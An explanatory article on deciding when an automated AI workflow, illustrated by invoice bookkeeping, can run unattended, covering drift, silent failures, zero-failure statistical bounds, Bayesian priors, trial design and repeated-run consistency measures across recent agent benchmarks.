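# When an automated AI workflow can run unattended, and how to detect drift in it

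## What it means to let an AI workflow run unattended

An AI workflow is a task that a language model carries out repeatedly under the same instructions, such as sorting incoming mail, summarising new files or copying figures from documents into a database. The workflow, or pipeline, includes the model, its instructions, the material it reads, the software tools it calls and the place where its output goes. A run is one execution of the workflow, from the event that starts it to the output. A workflow runs unattended when no person checks each output before it takes effect.

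Someone who asks a question in a chat window usually reads the answer, but a scheduled task runs without anyone waiting for its output. Scheduling is now an ordinary consumer feature. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task on a paid plan can run as often as once an hour or start when a message arrives. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can run customers' scheduled tasks on its own servers, so they continue when the customer's laptop is closed. Common advice is to check the first few runs of such a task and then let it work alone.

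The example used throughout is a firm that receives 100 supplier invoices a day. For each invoice, the workflow reads the document, extracts the amount, chooses an account code (the number that tells the bookkeeping system what kind of expense this is) and writes an entry to the ledger, the firm's record of its transactions. Each invoice is one run. An entry is wrong if its amount or code differs from what a careful bookkeeper would have entered. At the start, 2% of entries are wrong, an average of two a day. After a later change, 6% are wrong, an average of six a day. Over a month of 20 working days, the first rate produces about 40 wrong entries and the second about 120.

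These rates are assumptions, and 2% is rather optimistic. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a tool named LlamaExtractor read 94% of invoice fields correctly, and 91% of the fields in line items, the rows that list each product or service. Errors accumulate across fields, so even if an invoice needed only two fields and errors were independent, about 12% of invoices would have at least one mistake at the 94% rate. The test covered one tool on one curated set of documents, so it doesn't establish a general error rate for invoices.

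### The parts of a workflow

A workflow has seven parts that can go wrong or change, and several are outside the control of the person who set it up.

| Part | In the invoice workflow | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The arrival of an email that carries an invoice | The firm, or its mail provider |
| Instructions | A written prompt: which amount to take, how to choose a code, what to do with an illegible page | The firm |
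| Model | A particular language model with particular settings | The firm, or the model's developer |
| Input data | The invoice, the list of suppliers, the list of account codes | Suppliers, and the firm's accountants |
| Tools | Text recognition for scanned pages, the connection to the ledger | Software vendors and administrators |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier runs, such as the code a supplier's invoices usually get | The workflow itself, run by run |
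| Output | An entry in the ledger | The firm, or the ledger's vendor |

Instructions matter more in an unattended workflow than in a conversation, where the user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message. Anthropic tells its customers that the prompt of a scheduled task must be self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. The tools also deserve a second look, because a new task includes all of the customer's connectors by default. A connector is a link to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a chat system, and the model can write to that service as well as read from it.

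How closely one run resembles the next depends on stored memory. OpenAI's documentation page *Automations* describes two ways to schedule work in Codex, the company's agent for programming and related work. A standalone automation starts fresh each time, while a thread automation returns to the same conversation and keeps its context. In a standalone automation, the five-hundredth invoice is processed with the same prompt and the same empty memory as the first. If the workflow keeps one long conversation, the five-hundredth run also reads what earlier runs left there, including their mistakes, and nobody could have tested that state on the first day.

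The output determines how much harm an error can do and how long there is to catch it. Vendors use "unattended" for quite different degrees of freedom. Codex puts findings in an inbox, where a person may still read them before acting. In ChatGPT, a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, and it then pauses until the user reviews the action. DualEntry, an accounting software company, is stricter in its guide to scheduled agents. It bars unattended runs from approving, rejecting or bulk-reclassifying records, even when the agent's owner has permission to do so, and advises customers to schedule only lists, reports and summaries on which a person then acts. The invoice workflow's entry is in the ledger as soon as the run ends, without prior review, and payments and monthly accounts may be based on it.

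### The advice to check the first runs

OpenAI recommends that Codex users test a prompt by hand in an ordinary conversation before scheduling it. The test should confirm that the prompt is clear and has the right scope, that the model and its tools behave as expected, and that the resulting file changes can be reviewed. Once scheduled runs begin, OpenAI advises users to "review the first few outputs and adjust the prompt or cadence as needed." The page doesn't specify how many outputs to review, an error rate at which to stop, or a routine for the months afterwards.

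Such brief advice is defensible in its original setting, because a programmer who schedules Codex to look for bugs will often review the proposed change before adopting it. OpenAI's short tutorial *Automations* (2026) likewise has Codex return at the set time and present its result for review, and it lists "easy to review" as one mark of a good automation. The advice becomes a problem when a user applies it to work whose results nobody reads.

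Other guidance includes more preparation. DualEntry tells customers to run the exact instruction by hand, under the same settings as the scheduled agent, and trace the figures back to the source records. They then allow exactly one live run on a temporary schedule before setting the real one. OpenAI's template for repeated office operations, such as sending batches of invitations or changing access rights, includes a dry run where the workflow supports one. It then requires a success or failure row for every item and evidence that someone can inspect, such as a log or a results file. Applied to invoices, this would give the firm 100 rows a day. That is more informative than a message that the job has finished, although a row marked "success" may mean only that the ledger accepted the entry.

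Early checks are good at finding faults that affect every run. If the workflow reads the wrong mailbox, lacks permission to write to the ledger or covers all of a group's companies when it should cover one, the first output will probably reveal it. DualEntry's procedure is largely designed to catch faults of this kind, and a single live run may be enough to find them. But that run may miss a fault that affects one invoice in fifty, and it cannot reveal one that develops later.

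The advice therefore treats three questions as one: how often the workflow fails now, whether later runs will resemble the first ones, and whether anyone would notice if they did not.

Checking early outputs gives some evidence about the present failure rate, though a few clean runs prove less than they seem to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems can behave differently under identical input conditions, so even the same invoice may come out differently on a second attempt. Whether later runs will resemble the early ones also depends on what suppliers, software vendors and the firm's own staff do next, which first-day checks can't determine. If the firm stops checking after the early runs, it will miss changes that further checks would have revealed.

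### Constant errors, drift and silent failure

Suppose a workflow enters 100 invoices a day, and a bookkeeper checks the first ten, finds nothing wrong and stops. In the third week, a supplier complains of an underpayment. The workflow may have had the same error rate since the first day rather than getting worse, since a workflow that gets 2% of its entries wrong will usually get ten in a row right. If so, looking for a recent change would waste time, and the firm has to either improve the workflow or accept about two wrong entries a day.

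Drift is a change over time in a workflow's inputs, components or behaviour that alters the quality of its output. The move from 2% to 6% is drift, whether it happens overnight or over a quarter. The word has a wider meaning in machine learning, where "data drift" means a change in the inputs alone, and Rao and colleagues use it that way. A new invoice layout that the workflow reads correctly would be data drift, but it is not drift as defined here because the ledger is as accurate as before.

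A single day's error count is seldom enough to confirm drift or rule it out. If errors occur independently, a workflow with a steady 2% error rate will still produce five or more wrong entries on about one day in twenty. At a 6% error rate, it will produce two or fewer on about one day in eighteen. Even these comparisons require someone to count the wrong entries, which nobody does in an unattended workflow unless the firm arranges for it.

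A silent failure produces no error signal that a person can act on, and it can be old or new. If the workflow has always given one supplier's invoices a plausible but wrong code, the failure is silent but not drift, because the error has been there from the start. If the accountants renumber the codes and the ledger starts rejecting entries with an error message that somebody reads, the workflow has drifted, but the firm finds out the same morning. Drift does more harm when it is silent, because wrong entries accumulate until somebody looks.

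The definition follows Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, who studied failures whose error signal "never reaches a human in actionable form." The word "actionable" is useful because an error message may sit in a log that nobody opens, or an alert may lack the information needed to find the fault, and for the firm either is much the same as no message. In Wu's own system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, a person reading the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the automatic checks mostly reported that all was well. That figure comes from one system whose operators classified the incidents themselves, and it excludes failures that nobody discovered. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) also identifies 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded agent runs, though on security-focused programming tasks, which are very different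 from bookkeeping.

### Why a completed run can contain a wrong answer

The measurements that software companies have used for decades to monitor unattended programs can miss a rise in an AI workflow's mistakes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, the standard account, recommends measuring latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how near the system is to its capacity). A firm that tracked all four for its invoice workflow might see that 100 invoices arrived, each took the usual time, the ledger returned no errors and there was capacity to spare. All four measurements could stay the same if the share of wrong account codes rose from 2% to 6%.

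Google's definition of an error includes a response that reports success but carries the wrong content. Its engineers note that only an end-to-end test, which runs the whole system and inspects the output, can detect such a response. This test is fairly simple for a web page because the engineers know what the page should contain. It is harder for invoices because each one is new, so somebody has to work out the right code before checking the workflow's answer. Doing that for all 100 invoices means repeating much of the work that the firm wanted to automate.

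The status labels on scheduled AI tasks have the same limit. In Anthropic's list of past runs, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without Claude Code, the agent that carries out the task, reporting a failure. A blocked network request, a missing tool or work that the model could not complete appears only in the run's transcript, which Anthropic tells customers to read. DualEntry warns that its scheduled agents "fail quietly". For instance, if an agent's owner has not personally authorised a connector, the run returns nothing and raises no obvious error. Someone who expects a report may notice that it is missing, unless they assume that an empty report means there was nothing to report.

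A program can check some of the content of every entry without a human reader, such as whether an invoice's net amount, tax and any rounding add up to the gross amount. In *Invoice Information Extraction*, LlamaExtractor's output passed 93% of such consistency checks. A failed check is a good reason to send the invoice to a person. But the numbers can add up even when the entry is wrong, for example when the workflow has booked an invoice for office chairs as travel.

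NIST, the American standards agency that published the work of Rao and colleagues, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended. Practitioners at NIST's workshops and the papers its staff reviewed described basic open problems in functionality monitoring, including how to detect drift, how to set a baseline for comparison and where to find reliable right answers. The publication collects expert opinion and does not measure how often monitoring fails. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a firm can buy a finished monitoring solution along with its model.

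### Where later failures come from

A workflow that did well in its first week can fail later for several reasons, sometimes for more than one at once:

- As a task gets longer or its stored history grows, the model may lose track of instructions and facts that it handled correctly at the start.
- The developer of the model may alter or replace it while the firm's prompt stays the same.
- New suppliers and new layouts change what the workflow has to read, and a new accounting rule can make yesterday's right answer wrong.
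- A technical fault may hand the model an empty, incomplete or outdated document, from which it produces an entry that looks normal.
- Somebody may edit the prompt, replace a tool or widen a permission after the trial, so that the firm is running a workflow it never tested.
- The people who still review outputs may check less carefully after a long stretch without visible errors.

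## What a few successful runs prove

If a bookkeeper checks the first few invoices and finds no mistakes, that limits how high the workflow's error rate can plausibly be. The limit can be calculated by assuming that every invoice has the same probability p of coming out wrong and that the runs are independent, meaning that a mistake on one invoice doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. One run then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.

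A workflow that gets 2% of its entries wrong will get the first ten right about 82% of the time, and one that gets 6% wrong will still do so about 54% of the time. Ten correct entries therefore hardly help the firm tell whether to expect 40 wrong entries a month or 120. They are stronger evidence against much higher error rates, since a workflow that gets 30% wrong would get ten right in a row only about 3% of the time.

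### The zero-failure bound

By convention, statisticians rule out every error rate at which a perfect result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. It is 45% after five clean runs and 26% after ten. The firm needs 59 clean runs to bring it to 5%, and 299 to bring it to 1%. To rule out failure rates above 2%, the firm needs 149 clean runs, which is a day and a half of invoices with every entry checked and no mistake found.

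Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use the same formula in reverse to decide how large a test should be. They study software that estimates a customer's age at a shop's self-checkout, where the serious mistake is to let a minor through. They calculate that a test needs 58.4 trials for a failure rate below 5% and 1,496.3 for a rate below 0.2%, and round these up to 60 and 1,500.

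The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Doctors needed it because surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the advice in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when endoscopic surgery was spreading, and limited the rule to more than 30 cases. With fewer, it puts the bound too high, for example at 60% instead of 45% for five runs. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact figure from three runs upwards and is still easy to calculate by hand.

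A firm that insists on 59 correct invoices in a row will reject many acceptable workflows. A workflow with a steady 2% error rate, which the firm might be happy with, has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 right. The firm can allow for some errors by checking more runs. One error in 93 runs, or two in 124, supports the same 5% limit on the error rate as none in 59.

The 45% bound after five clean runs is the highest error rate that those runs don't rule out. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is not the chance that the sixth invoice will be wrong. A workflow with a 1% error rate and one with a 40% error rate can both produce five clean runs, and the bound is 45% in both cases. Calculating the chance of an error on the next run requires an assumption about how plausible different error rates were before the trial began.

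### The chance that the next runs succeed

Bayesian statistics starts from such a statement, called a prior: a distribution of belief over the possible error rates. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. After n clean runs, each rate p is weighted by (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced them. Averaging the chance of m further clean runs over these weights gives

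∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For a single further run, the result is (n + 1)/(n + 2), known as the rule of succession and usually credited to Laplace.

| Clean runs | Highest error rate not excluded | Chance that the next run is right | Chance that the next 100 are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 86% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 92% | 10% |
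| 59 | 5% | 98% | 38% |
| 299 | 1% | 99.7% | 75% |

The two right-hand columns explain much of the appeal of a quick check. After five good invoices, the sixth has an 86% chance of being good. But the firm will process 100 invoices tomorrow without looking at them, and the chance that all of them are correct is only 6%. That 6% comes mainly from the possibility that the error rate is very low. If every run were known to have an 86% chance of success, 100 correct invoices in a row would be practically impossible.

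In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program work for t hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of working for another t hours. For discrete runs, the chance that n clean runs will be followed by another n + 1 is exactly one half.

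### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

The 50:50 result was part of an argument about aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour directly prompted the argument. An observer without prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation to expect another billion at even odds.

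Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating test times. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

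Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can also take impractically long to show that a program meets a reliability target. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are found first, so each repair leaves rarer ones that take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th failure and the 130th. The total testing time needed to reach each estimate rose from 22 times that estimate to 70 times.

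An invoice workflow doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and a few days of full checking can show that its error rate is no higher than 1%. But the argument still applies to rare and expensive mistakes. To be assured that no more than one invoice in 100,000 sends money to a fraudster's bank account, the firm would need about 300,000 clean runs, or twelve and a half years of invoices. Butler and Finelli add that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Here, a bookkeeper would have to check every invoice counted in the test.

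Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which leads designers to use separate and redundant safety mechanisms. The firm could similarly require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. It would then need far less evidence about how the workflow handles those payments.

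### What weakens the bound

These calculations assume that the checked runs are independent, that the reviewer notices every mistake, and that the workflow tested is the same one that will later run unattended. When one of these assumptions fails, the real upper limit on the error rate is usually higher than the formula gives.

If 59 invoices come from only 12 suppliers, and the workflow gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the firm has seen only 12 independent results. With 12, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22% rather than 5%, so the choice of trial cases matters as well as their number.

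*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures may cluster. Difficult inputs may arrive one after another, the operating environment may gradually become more demanding, or a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. A workflow that keeps notes between runs is vulnerable to this last problem, because one wrong account code in its notes can cause it to miscode every later invoice from the same supplier.

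The model describes clustering with x, the overall probability that a run fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts separated by long clean stretches, and a short trial may fall entirely within one. For example, if half of all failures are followed by another, 59 clean runs rule out only error rates above 8.9%.

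If a reviewer catches only a share s of the errors, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of s × p, where p is the true error rate. A clean trial puts an upper bound on that product, so the bound on p is the usual bound divided by s. With 59 clean runs and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the bound rises from 5% to 8.3%. The firm would need 99 clean runs to get back to 5%.

The correction is simple, but the firm seldom knows s, which probably differs between kinds of error. A bookkeeper may notice almost every misplaced decimal point but almost never notice that the workflow has booked office chairs as travel. If the reviewer never recognises a kind of mistake, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

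If the firm changes the prompt until the first 20 invoices come out right, those invoices can't also serve as an independent test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues encounter a simple version of this problem. They choose the software's age threshold after the test, at the lowest value that catches every minor in the sample, and warn that this can make the software look more reliable than a threshold fixed beforehand would. In a simulation with 60 minors, this method gave a threshold of 23.4 years. A separate sample of 600 needed 26.9, so the first threshold would have let at least one of those minors through. A prompt can be fitted to its test cases much more closely than a single threshold can, because its author can add a special instruction for every invoice that went wrong.

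The cautious course is to stop editing and count from zero on new invoices, but an error that led to the edit may still deserve some weight. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright: after a repair, keeping the old failures in the count and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more conservative than starting again with a blank record. In one of their examples, a safety system needs 4,602 correct responses if it has never failed and 9,229 responses in total if it has failed once. A prompt edit that plainly fixed one problem can still cause new mistakes, and only further runs will reveal them.

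If a firm counts trial runs that a person helped with as successes, its record measures the person and the workflow together. For example, the workflow may have stopped to ask which of two totals to use, or a bookkeeper may have corrected the account code before the entry reached the ledger. If someone stepped in on eight of 59 invoices, and those entries would otherwise have been wrong, the workflow alone failed on about 14%. The firm needs a log of these interventions because the finished ledger doesn't show them.

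The bound applies to the workflow as it was during the trial. Butler and Finelli assume a constant probability of failure and note that if it changed, more testing would be needed, since testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

### How prior knowledge can justify trust after fewer runs

Few people start a trial with no relevant knowledge. A firm that has used a similar workflow for a year has little reason to think a 90% error rate is as plausible as a 1% one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative", partly because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. After five clean runs, the uniform prior gives a 6% chance that the next 100 will all succeed, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone without prior knowledge, gives 22%.

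The article also warns that cautious figures may backfire in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly says that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when one combines several bounds. After 59 clean invoices, the firm could put the rates of wrong amounts and wrong codes at up to 5% each, then add them to get 10%. But the same 59 runs contained no mistake of either kind, so the limit for any mistake is also 5%.

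Suppose another office has run the identical workflow on 200 comparable invoices and found two errors. Adding these results to a uniform prior gives an expected error rate of 1.5% before the local trial starts. Ten clean local runs lower it to 1.4%. Without the other office's record, the same ten runs would give 8.3%. The firm can reasonably trust the workflow after ten runs, but nearly all of that trust comes from the 200 earlier invoices. If those were easier than the firm's own, ten runs are too few to correct the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example: someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

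### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior requires a belief about every possible error rate, and hardly anyone has evidence that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

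If the firm processing the invoices needs an error rate of at most 5%, and its evidence justifies 75% confidence that the rate is 1% or less, the least favourable prior puts that 75% at exactly 1%, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above 5%, where clean runs are as likely as they can be for an unacceptable workflow. The firm's confidence that the rate is acceptable then rises from 75% to 82% after ten clean runs, and reaches 95% after 45. A firm that could justify 90% confidence at the start would need only 19 clean runs to reach 95%, while one that started at 50% would need 72.

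Prior knowledge can therefore save much checking even when the firm interprets it pessimistically, but the saving depends heavily on details that assessors often fill in for convenience. Salako and Muhammad compared a uniform prior with conservative priors that kept only three of its probabilities, those of a very low, a low and a higher failure rate. With the uniform prior, 4,602 correct responses were enough to support three claims about future performance, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 responses would be correct. With the conservative priors, the same claims required about 39,000 to 52,000 correct responses. Most of the apparent saving came from the uniform prior's smooth shape between those few points.

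In Salako and Zhao's main example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and needs assurance that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, every success raises the assessor's confidence. But if the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that results cluster, confidence first rises and then falls as successes accumulate. This happens because a longer perfect record makes other explanations more plausible, such as unusually easy test cases or checks that missed failures.

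A long clean record is still good evidence if the system could be completely free of faults, though confidence levels off below certainty. In some of Salako and Zhao's calculations, a few isolated failures followed by long success support more confidence than a spotless record, because they show that failures can occur and be noticed without continuing. They don't expect driving software built on machine learning to be perfect, and the invoice firm has no more reason to expect perfection from a language model. At a 2% error rate, a run of 300 invoices would be entirely correct about once in 430 tries. If a reviewer reports such a streak, the reviewer's work is worth checking before concluding that the workflow is exceptionally good.

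### What the prior can rest on

Salako and Muhammad mention successful operation elsewhere, components that engineers have already analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process as possible evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence but expect only modest help from it. Experience with similar products leaves it uncertain whether the earlier sample was large enough and whether the new product belongs to the same group. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A firm in the same position might ask whether the other office used the same model, prompt and list of account codes, and whether its suppliers send similar documents. Each difference is a reason to give the earlier record less weight.

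A good record in building such systems has the same limitation. If a consultant's first five automations all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the rule of succession still gives the sixth about a one in seven chance of missing its targets.

Prior evidence may also be a reason for more checking. The LlamaExtractor test suggests an error rate of about 12% for two-field invoices. At that rate, a workflow would still get ten in a row right 28% of the time. If that test is a firm's best outside evidence, ten clean runs aren't enough to conclude that its own error rate is 1%.

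### From an error rate to a month of invoices

The firm processes about 2,000 invoices a month, so even a 5% error rate would mean about 100 wrong entries a month. At the highest error rates that clean trials leave open, the firm could expect about 900 wrong entries a month after five clean runs, 520 after ten, 100 after 59 and 20 after 299. If the reviewer of the 59 runs caught only 60% of errors, the figure of 100 rises to 165. The firm would be unlucky to have a workflow with an error rate at these limits. With a uniform prior, the expected number of wrong entries is about 170 a month after ten clean runs and 33 after 59.

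These are expected numbers, and the actual count will vary around them. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that others have wrongly taken the rule to mean that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future study. After 100 clean invoices, for instance, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, or three expected errors in the next 100. But if the rate were 3%, about 35% of batches of 100 would contain four or more errors.

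The firm can also start from the number of wrong entries it will accept and work out how many clean runs it needs. An average of 40 a month is an error rate of 2%, which requires 149 clean runs. An average of ten a month is a rate of 0.5%, which requires 598, or six working days in which someone checks every invoice and finds no errors.

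## How to design the trial period

If a trial of 149 invoices finds no errors, it supports a 2% upper limit on the error rate only for invoices like those 149. If the firm checks the first 149 to arrive after launch, the trial covers only a day and a half. The sample then includes only suppliers that billed on those days, and probably no month-end invoices. A supplier that bills quarterly may not appear for weeks.

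The firm can cover a full cycle much faster by starting with archived invoices. A sensible trial first replays these invoices, then moves to shadow runs, in which the workflow processes new invoices but its output has no effect. It ends with live runs in which a person approves every entry before it reaches the ledger.

### Choosing the cases

The bookkeeper who does the work now can list the kinds of invoice that arrive in a year. Suppose there are six, with the shares of volume shown below. The two right-hand columns give the result of drawing 60 trial cases at random.

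| Kind of invoice | Share of volume | Expected number in 60 | Chance that the 60 contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, regular supplier | 80% | 48 | 0% |
| New supplier | 8% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| Month-end invoice for work in two months | 6% | 3.6 | 2% |
| Foreign currency | 3% | 1.8 | 16% |
| Duplicate of an earlier invoice | 2% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Damaged or barely legible file | 1% | 0.6 | 55% |

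Damaged files make up 1% of volume, or about 20 invoices a month. A random sample of 60 invoices has a 55% chance of including none of them and a 33% chance of including exactly one. One correct result is very little evidence, since the upper bound on the failure rate for damaged files would still be 95%. If the workflow invents an amount whenever it can't read a page, a random trial of this size will miss the problem more often than not.

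If the firm takes ten cases of each kind instead, a fault that affects every damaged file is certain to appear, and one that affects half of them will be missed in only about one in 1,000 trials. A fault that affects a tenth of damaged files would still be missed 35% of the time, and ten clean results leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for that kind.

The even spread gives a less precise estimate of the overall error rate, because it includes only ten of the ordinary invoices that make up most of the volume. Sixty randomly drawn cases with no errors limit the overall rate to about 5%, but with sixty evenly spread cases it could still be 21%, if all the errors fall on ordinary invoices. The firm therefore needs both samples. It can use the even spread in the replay, where it chooses cases from the archive, and the shadow runs then supply 100 invoices a day in their natural proportions.

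Errors in an evenly spread trial have to be weighted by volume to estimate the workflow's error rate. If five of the ten damaged files come out wrong and everything else is right, the errors make up 8.3% of the trial cases but only 0.5% of invoices when weighted by volume, or about ten wrong entries a month. The firm could send damaged files to a person and automate the rest.

A model's performance can differ greatly between kinds of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retail tasks and 8% of those at car insurance. The newer Claude Opus 5 did better on both, but still ranged from 81% on retail to 50% on bookings. The gap between two kinds of invoice may be smaller, since they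 have more in common than retail and car insurance do, but you can only find out by testing each kind separately.

The firm should also keep the trial cases away from whoever writes the prompt. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an AI system builds a tool that flags faulty supplier invoices. The 60 test invoices include several fault types missing from the examples the system sees while building, so it has to ask the customer about them. Withholding one or two kinds of case in this way shows how the workflow handles cases its author didn't foresee. The benchmark also separately scores the share of faulty invoices that the tool flags, because a missed fault is the expensive error.

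### Replaying past invoices

In a replay, the workflow processes old invoices and a program compares each result with the entry in the ledger. The firm can test the workflow on a year of month ends in an afternoon.

For each old invoice, the workflow must have access only to the data available when that invoice arrived. If it can read today's ledger, it will find the correct entry already there or reject the invoice as a duplicate. The firm needs copies of the ledger and any stored memory as they stood before the invoice arrived. Li and colleagues reset their simulated databases before every attempt, since repeated attempts mean little if one has access to data left by another.

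Known answers may also be wrong. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. A ledger filled in by busy people will contain mistakes too. When the workflow and the ledger disagree, a bookkeeper should check the invoice before counting an error against the workflow. The bookkeeper should also check some of the cases where the two agree, because a workflow that takes its account codes from past entries will repeat old mistakes.

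A replay can't include future suppliers and layouts. The archive may lack the worst files if the bookkeeper deleted them and asked for better copies. The replay also doesn't test whether a new email starts the workflow or whether the ledger accepts its entries.

### Running the same invoice several times

A correct result in the replay may be luck, since the same invoice can come out differently on another attempt. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this called pass^k, which is the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, while pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or nearly 100%.

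Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a test suite can for code. The invoice workflow makes one attempt and writes the result to the ledger, so a high pass@k is weak evidence that the entry will be correct.

To estimate pass^k, the firm runs each case n times, counts the correct results c, and averages

(c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)

over the cases. If an invoice comes out right in nine of ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, so its estimated pass^5 is 50%.

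The figure of 43% assumes that every invoice is equally difficult. If the workflow instead always gets 90% of invoices right and always gets the other 10% wrong, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is also 90%. The chance of getting eight *different* random invoices right in a row is 43% in both cases. A single run exposes an invoice that always fails, and the firm can then fix the workflow for that kind of invoice or exclude it. Erratic failures are harder to catch. An invoice that the workflow gets right 80% of the time will usually pass one check, but it will pass eight in a row only 17% of the time.

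Once the firm knows the right answers, repeating the cases takes little work because a program can mark the results. Running each of 60 cases eight times gives 480 runs, about five days of normal use of the model. These runs cover only 60 invoices, so even if all 480 are clean, they don't justify the zero-failure bound for 480 separate invoices.

### How consistent current agents are

Several recent studies have repeated tasks in this way. Li and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the databases ended in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. *CFAgentBench* (2026) runs each of its 40 construction-finance tasks five times, and some of these tasks involve coding invoices. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of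 50 desktop-computer tasks.

| Source | Model | One attempt succeeds | All k attempts succeed | All k, if attempts were independent and tasks equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (k = 20) | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (k = 20) | below 0.01% |
| *CFAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% (k = 5) | 14% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% (k = 5) | 0.5% |
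| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 80% (k = 5) | 49% |

In every row, full success is far more common than it would be if failures were random, so failures are concentrated in particular tasks. This is a strong reason to test varied invoices during the trial. But the degree of concentration differs between models, and the success rate on one attempt isn't enough to determine it. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests aircraft emergency procedures, two models each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one completed 51% of the tasks in all three runs and the other 43%.

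GPT-6 Astra's desktop results are the best evidence that repeated runs may become less important. It got full marks every time on 40 of the 50 tasks, never on five, and sometimes on the other five, so one run per task would have exposed nearly all of its weaknesses. These results cover one model on one fairly small set of tasks, but a firm can cheaply test whether its own workflow behaves the same way.

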